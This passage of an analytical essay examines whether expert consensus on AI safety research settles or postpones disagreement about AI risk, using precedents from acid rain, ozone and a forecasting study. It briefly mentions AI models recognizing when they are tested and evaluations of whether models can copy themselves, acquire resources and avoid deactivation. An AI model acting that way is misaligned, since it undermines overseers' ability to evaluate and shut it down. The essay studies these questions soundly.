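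A smaller group has also agreed on advice to governments. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang signed a declaration that calls on states to recognize the shared threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) reports that Tegmark and Lan Xue, another committee member, joined other Chinese and American scholars at the US Capitol in April to warn about existential risks. These cases show that agreement between Chinese and Western researchers can extend to policy. But these people were already seriously concerned about extreme risks, so it is unclear whether a group as mixed as the full list of contributors would have signed.

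Defenders of the Consensus can reply that it was never presented as settling policy. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 edition as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". This is a good answer to anyone who treats the two statements as proof that the Consensus failed, but a weaker one on funding and information sharing. Bengio and colleagues hope to inform research funding and to encourage competitors to share what they learn, so readers can fairly judge the document by whether those things happen.

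The Consensus is also not completely neutral about whether to build advanced AI. Both editions present safety research as a way to help people "embrace AI with confidence" and give "maximal space for innovation". Someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence can support every test on the list but reject these reasons for running them.

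## Does agreeing on research settle the disagreement about risk or postpone it?

Agreeing on research mostly postpones the disagreement about risk. Research can help answer some of the factual questions behind it, but not the question of whose harm should come first, and the two sides may still disagree strongly even after good answers. How much damage the postponement does depends on what governments and companies do in the meantime.

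### The charge of postponement

Critics can argue that postponing the disagreement favours whoever gains from the present arrangements. Experts who agree to study a danger have not agreed on what result would change their minds, so each new finding may leave them still disagreeing. Meanwhile, companies keep building and selling AI, and a government that would rather not regulate them can say it is waiting for the evidence. The delay hurts those whom AI already harms and, if the most worried experts are right, everyone else too.

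*How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) gives a reason to doubt that research will settle the disagreement about risk. Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argues that research on climate change, nuclear waste and genetically modified crops often deepened political disputes even though the scientists did their jobs well. A complex problem yields so many sound facts that each side can build a respectable case from them, which Sarewitz calls an "excess of objectivity".

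In one example, oceanographers designed an experiment to measure global warming by timing sound waves across long stretches of ocean. Biologists and environmentalists feared that the noise would hurt whales. An official study could neither confirm the danger nor rule it out. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their objections. A more precise study might have reduced the uncertainty, but people would still have had to decide how much risk to whales a better record of ocean temperature was worth.

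Differences in scientists' training can produce the same split without any conflict of interest. In 2001 two Berkeley researchers reported that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, judged the paper by the standards of genetic engineering and thought it worthless. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move between cultivated and wild plants, agreed that half of it was weak but found the other half well supported. AI safety and AI ethics researchers can likewise disagree about what to conclude from a system's failure.

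Sarewitz concludes that a society should argue openly about values and agree on some goals before it decides what research to fund. The Singapore Consensus reverses this order. Sarewitz's model for this is the disputed US presidential election of 2000, in which the certified margin in Florida was 537 votes and more than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted. Experts could have studied those ballots for years, but the courts and politicians reached a decision in 36 days, and the country broadly accepted the new president. A later unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots were treated as valid.

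A country can settle its own rules by a vote or a court ruling, but no institution can do this for every state and company that builds advanced AI. If research had to wait until the world agreed on values, it might never start.

Sarewitz's evidence has two other weaknesses. First, nearly all of the examples are disputes that stayed heated, so they leave out questions that research settled before a controversy could develop. Second, growing uncertainty can be a sign of progress. For more than a decade, government researchers estimated that 0.1 to 1 millimetre of water a year flowed through the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. After scientists tunnelled in and sampled the rock, outside experts widened the range to between 1 and 30 millimetres. Sarewitz treats this as a case of research adding uncertainty, but the research also showed that a convenient estimate was probably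 wrong. Likewise, it was useful to learn that some AI models recognize when they are being tested, even though this has made evaluations harder to trust.

Later writers have extended the complaint. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) observed that the political fight over global warming was more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research. That doesn't show the research caused the bitterness, and the article also blames partisanship in Congress and a failed UN conference. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that scientific debates are often open only to people with credentials, so they are a poor substitute for political ones. This applies to an AI research agenda too, because someone who lost a job or a benefit because of an AI system has a stake in the argument about risk but would rarely be invited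 to a technical meeting.

The argument that agreeing on research only postpones the disagreement about risk is most convincing when people disagree about values. Disputes about the size of a single risk seem to be more about causes and forecasts, which research is more likely to clarify.

### Sharing a test without sharing its meaning

People can also work together for decades without resolving their differences. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, founded in 1908. The museum depended on professors, amateur collectors, hired hands and university administrators, who did not all want the same thing from it. Its director, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell, wanted to learn how the environment drives evolution. A collector could enjoy finding a bird without caring about Grinnell's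 theories, and both could still use the same specimen.

Star and Griesemer call such a shared item a boundary object. It is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognize it as the same thing. It can be concrete, like a stuffed bird, or abstract, like the idea of a species. The museum also needed standard methods. Grinnell wrote strict rules for collecting and describing animals, which let many different people contribute to the same research collection.

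As a heading, "evaluation" meets only the first half of this definition. It is flexible, but the tests of discrimination and of loss of control that researchers put under it may have little in common except the name. A particular test with an agreed procedure comes closer to meeting both halves. One example is a test of whether leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed about AI risk, both sides considered this informative, but they would learn from opposite results. A positive result would impress the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one.

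So two groups can share a test without agreeing on what it means, if they standardize it. The museum comparison no longer holds when somebody has to act on the result. A collector and a zoologist could keep seeing different things in the same bird, but if an AI model fails a test, its developer must either release it or hold it back, and people who interpret the failure differently will want different decisions.

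### Acid rain: research without a decision attached

In the 1980s, the United States ran a large research programme on acid rain, a disputed hazard. According to the National Academies, President Jimmy Carter recommended a ten-year programme in August 1979, and Congress authorized it in June 1980. The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) cost about half a billion dollars and finished in 1990.

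By then Congress was already choosing a policy. Kulp, who had directed NAPAP's research, wrote in *Acid Rain* that each of the bills under debate would cut sulphur dioxide from coal-burning plants by about 10 million tons a year, roughly half, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Congress passed limits in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the same year the programme ended. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls* found that NAPAP's final assessment contributed significantly to science but left key gaps on the costs and benefits that mattered most to policy.

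The research had some effect. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* describes the 1990 amendments as the programme's legacy. NAPAP's studies had traced about two-thirds of sulphur dioxide emissions to power plants, and the law set its limits on those plants. The final assessment came too late to guide much of the debate, but earlier findings were available in time. It's unclear whether Congress would have acted sooner without a research programme to wait for.

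The results of the acid rain law count against the view that governments should wait for complete evidence. The White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health* reports that power plants cut emissions far beyond the law's goals, at a fraction of the predicted cost. The law let companies trade permits to pollute, so those that could cut emissions cheaply did more of the cutting. The government learned what the limits would cost by imposing them, after ten years of research had failed to settle the question. Some effects of AI rules may also be learned best this way. Nobody knows how much mandatory outside testing would slow companies down, and a trial would probably reveal more than another forecast.

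Like the Singapore process, NAPAP was not tied to a decision. Congress was not obliged to act if NAPAP found a certain level of damage, and the Consensus does not say what should happen if research shows that a model is dangerous. But the chemistry of acid rain stayed the same for a decade, whereas many items on the Singapore list changed in 14 months, so a ten-year AI programme might end up answering questions about systems no longer in use. The damage from acid rain also built up gradually, while some experts fear AI harms that would be sudden and irreversible.

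### Ozone: research and limits together

Research and binding limits advanced together in the case of the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in products such as insulating foam, were destroying ozone high in the atmosphere. American, British and international bodies then produced separate assessments, but none had enough authority to support a treaty. In 1985 hundreds of scientists from many countries wrote a joint assessment, which the National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) calls essential to breaking ten years of political deadlock. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the production and consumption of CFCs.

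Science was only one cause of the treaty limiting CFCs. Sarewitz considers the treaty the most obvious candidate for a dispute that science resolved, but he points out that diplomats were open to cuts before researchers had answered the main questions. The chemical company DuPont had also invented alternatives to CFCs, which gave industry a reason to support the limits.

Research continued after the treaty, but it now served the governments negotiating limits on the chemicals. The treaty set up expert panels, which reported about every four years on the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The technology panel brought together engineers from firms with the same practical problem, such as how to make insulating foam with less CFC, and let them work in confidence. Atmospheric scientists developed a single measure of the chlorine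 and bromine that threatened the ozone layer, so they could show negotiators how each proposed limit would affect the layer. Governments tightened the limits several times, and world emissions of the chemicals fell significantly.

The National Research Council found that the ozone treaty's atmospheric and technology panels had substantial influence on policy, but it saw no evidence that the effects panel did. Negotiators apparently didn't need increasingly precise estimates of the harm to health and crops to strengthen the treaty. This supports working on causes and remedies rather than ranking harms. But the negotiators already accepted that losing the ozone layer would be bad and that CFCs were to blame, whereas AI experts have no such agreement about loss of control.

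Parts of the ozone process could carry over to AI. The confidential groups of engineers resemble the areas of mutual interest in the Singapore documents, and a few trusted measures of dangerous capabilities would help negotiators. But the ozone problem involved relatively few companies and a small family of chemicals with substitutes. General-purpose AI has far more users and no harmless replacement, and no single number can measure its dangers. The biggest difference is that the ozone panels reported to governments that had accepted limits and met regularly to revise them, so a finding could lead to a tighter limit within a few years. The Consensus has no comparable group of governments to report to.

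### Which disagreements could research close?

People disagree about AI risk because they differ in their forecasts, standards of evidence and values. Forecasts are the easiest of the three to check against events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) looked for events that would bring the two sides' forecasts together.

In April and May 2023, a study funded by Open Philanthropy brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, and the other two were subject experts. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online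 and held calls in pairs, during which each had to summarize the other's view.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem either.

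The participants also suggested events that might change their minds, nearly all of which would or wouldn't happen by 2030. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about catastrophe if it occurred. The researchers worked out what they would think if it did not. Here are the median answers for six of the events:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk estimate: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes / if no |
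|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The typical superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
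| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The evaluation question was the best one for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair of opponents.

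Part of the reason is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later:

estimate now = (chance of yes × estimate after yes) + (chance of no × estimate after no)

Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, sees a 1% chance that evaluators will report a positive finding, and would raise the estimate to 1% if they did. Without a positive finding, the estimate must fall to about 0.09%, because the current estimate has to equal the weighted average of the possible later ones: (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × 0.09%) ≈ 0.1%. The sceptic will therefore almost certainly end up close to the original estimate. The same rule means that someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect a better than one-in-ten chance of later rising to 1%.

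The 5% figure is therefore an average over what the participants thought would happen, and a surprise could have a much larger effect. A positive finding would reduce the worried group's estimate from 250 times the sceptics' to 25 times, although the difference in percentage points would hardly change.

The rest of the table is less encouraging. For each group, the most informative question that could be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A theoretical solution to alignment would greatly reassure the worried group but would not change the typical sceptic's view, even though both gave it the same 5% chance. This fits Sarewitz's account of people who recognize different facts as relevant. The worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics relied more on how slowly the world usually changes. New facts can narrow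 this difference only if both sides accept them as relevant.

These numbers come from 22 people whom the researchers chose because they disagreed, and some of the answers were unstable. The evaluation question appeared twice in almost the same words, once for about ten minutes' thought and once for about an hour's. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of a positive finding was 40% the first time and 25% the second. Members of the same group also disagreed about what a disaster would mean. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two incidents, one worried participant would put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, and another at 6%.

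The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, so much of the disagreement is about timing. Several sceptics also thought their own low estimates were alarmingly high. One said that the policy response to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should be the same as to a 25% chance. Where people think this way, governments could agree on what to do without first resolving the difference in estimates.

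### Have events answered any of the questions?

AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which both groups had considered unlikely by 2030. Even if those results meet the exact terms of the mathematics question, the table shows that they should make little difference. The typical worried participant would be slightly less worried than if AI had failed, and the typical sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak guide to what people believed about catastrophe. Solving mathematics problems doesn't address the sceptics' doubts that AI would want to kill everyone or be able to.

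The evaluation question stays open until 31 December 2030. The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 are not enough to answer it, because evaluators would have to conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a test environment.

The larger forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022 has also had a follow-up. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference page, researchers found in September 2025 that superforecasters and AI experts had both badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given an average chance of only 9.7% to test results that AI systems then achieved. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on how fast AI improves, but it is much weaker evidence that they are wrong about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far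 accuracy up to 2030 should count as evidence about 2100. Asking the original 22 people for new estimates would be an easy way to learn whether the past three years have changed their views.

### The defence of waiting

Defenders of research agendas can reply that postponing an argument is sensible when people know too little to have it well. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that ignorance is the main kind of uncertainty about AI risk. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two others, and three sides you haven't seen. You know only that the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6.

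Two people who know exactly the same things could quote those two numbers and appear to disagree. Looking at a hidden side would narrow the range for both of them, to between 1/6 and 3/6 if it were blank and between 2/6 and 4/6 if it had a star. Some of the disagreement between sceptics and worried experts may be of this kind, although the forecasting study suggests that much of it is not. The defence also depends on the research being done before the risk is taken, and critics of AI companies think the companies are already taking it.

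Shared measurements offer a stronger defence, because they have worked before. The 1985 ozone assessment helped to end a long deadlock, and a common measure of chlorine and bromine let governments compare policies. AI researchers could make their measurements more useful by borrowing from Rosenberg and colleagues. Before an important test, people on both sides could write down what result they expected and how far each possible result would change their view. Neither side could then easily claim to have predicted the result all along. The Singapore documents recommend many tests but do not ask contributors to record these predictions.

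People who work together may also learn to disagree more precisely. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One said the work had shown when their collaborator's intuition held and when their own did, which is progress even though nobody conceded the argument.

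However, those scholars set out to test a disagreement. The Singapore process resembles compartmentalized coexistence, in which contributors never have to state where they differ, so its contributors will probably get less of this benefit.

### What would count against each side?

The critics would have to reconsider if shared tests changed minds or decisions. For example, sceptics might respond to a positive finding on the evaluation question by raising their estimates about as much as they had said they would. Or a government or company might decide in advance what it would do if a model failed a test, and then do it, for example by withholding a model it had planned to sell. Singapore, which hosted the research agenda, has called for countries to consider a UN convention on AI safeguards without waiting for the research to finish. That is mild evidence against the critics, but an actual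 convention with limits would be much stronger evidence.

The defenders' position would be weaker if the tests improved for several years and neither the experts' estimates nor the rules changed. The end of 2030 is a reasonable time to check, since most of the forecasting study's questions will have answers by then. Their position would be weaker still if officials or companies cited unfinished research as a reason not to deal with hazards that existing methods could reduce. The 2026 Consensus acknowledges that companies neglected some known precautions, but this doesn't show that the research agenda encouraged them to. Company statements and legislative records would be better evidence, because they would show whether opponents of a specific rule cited the need for more research.
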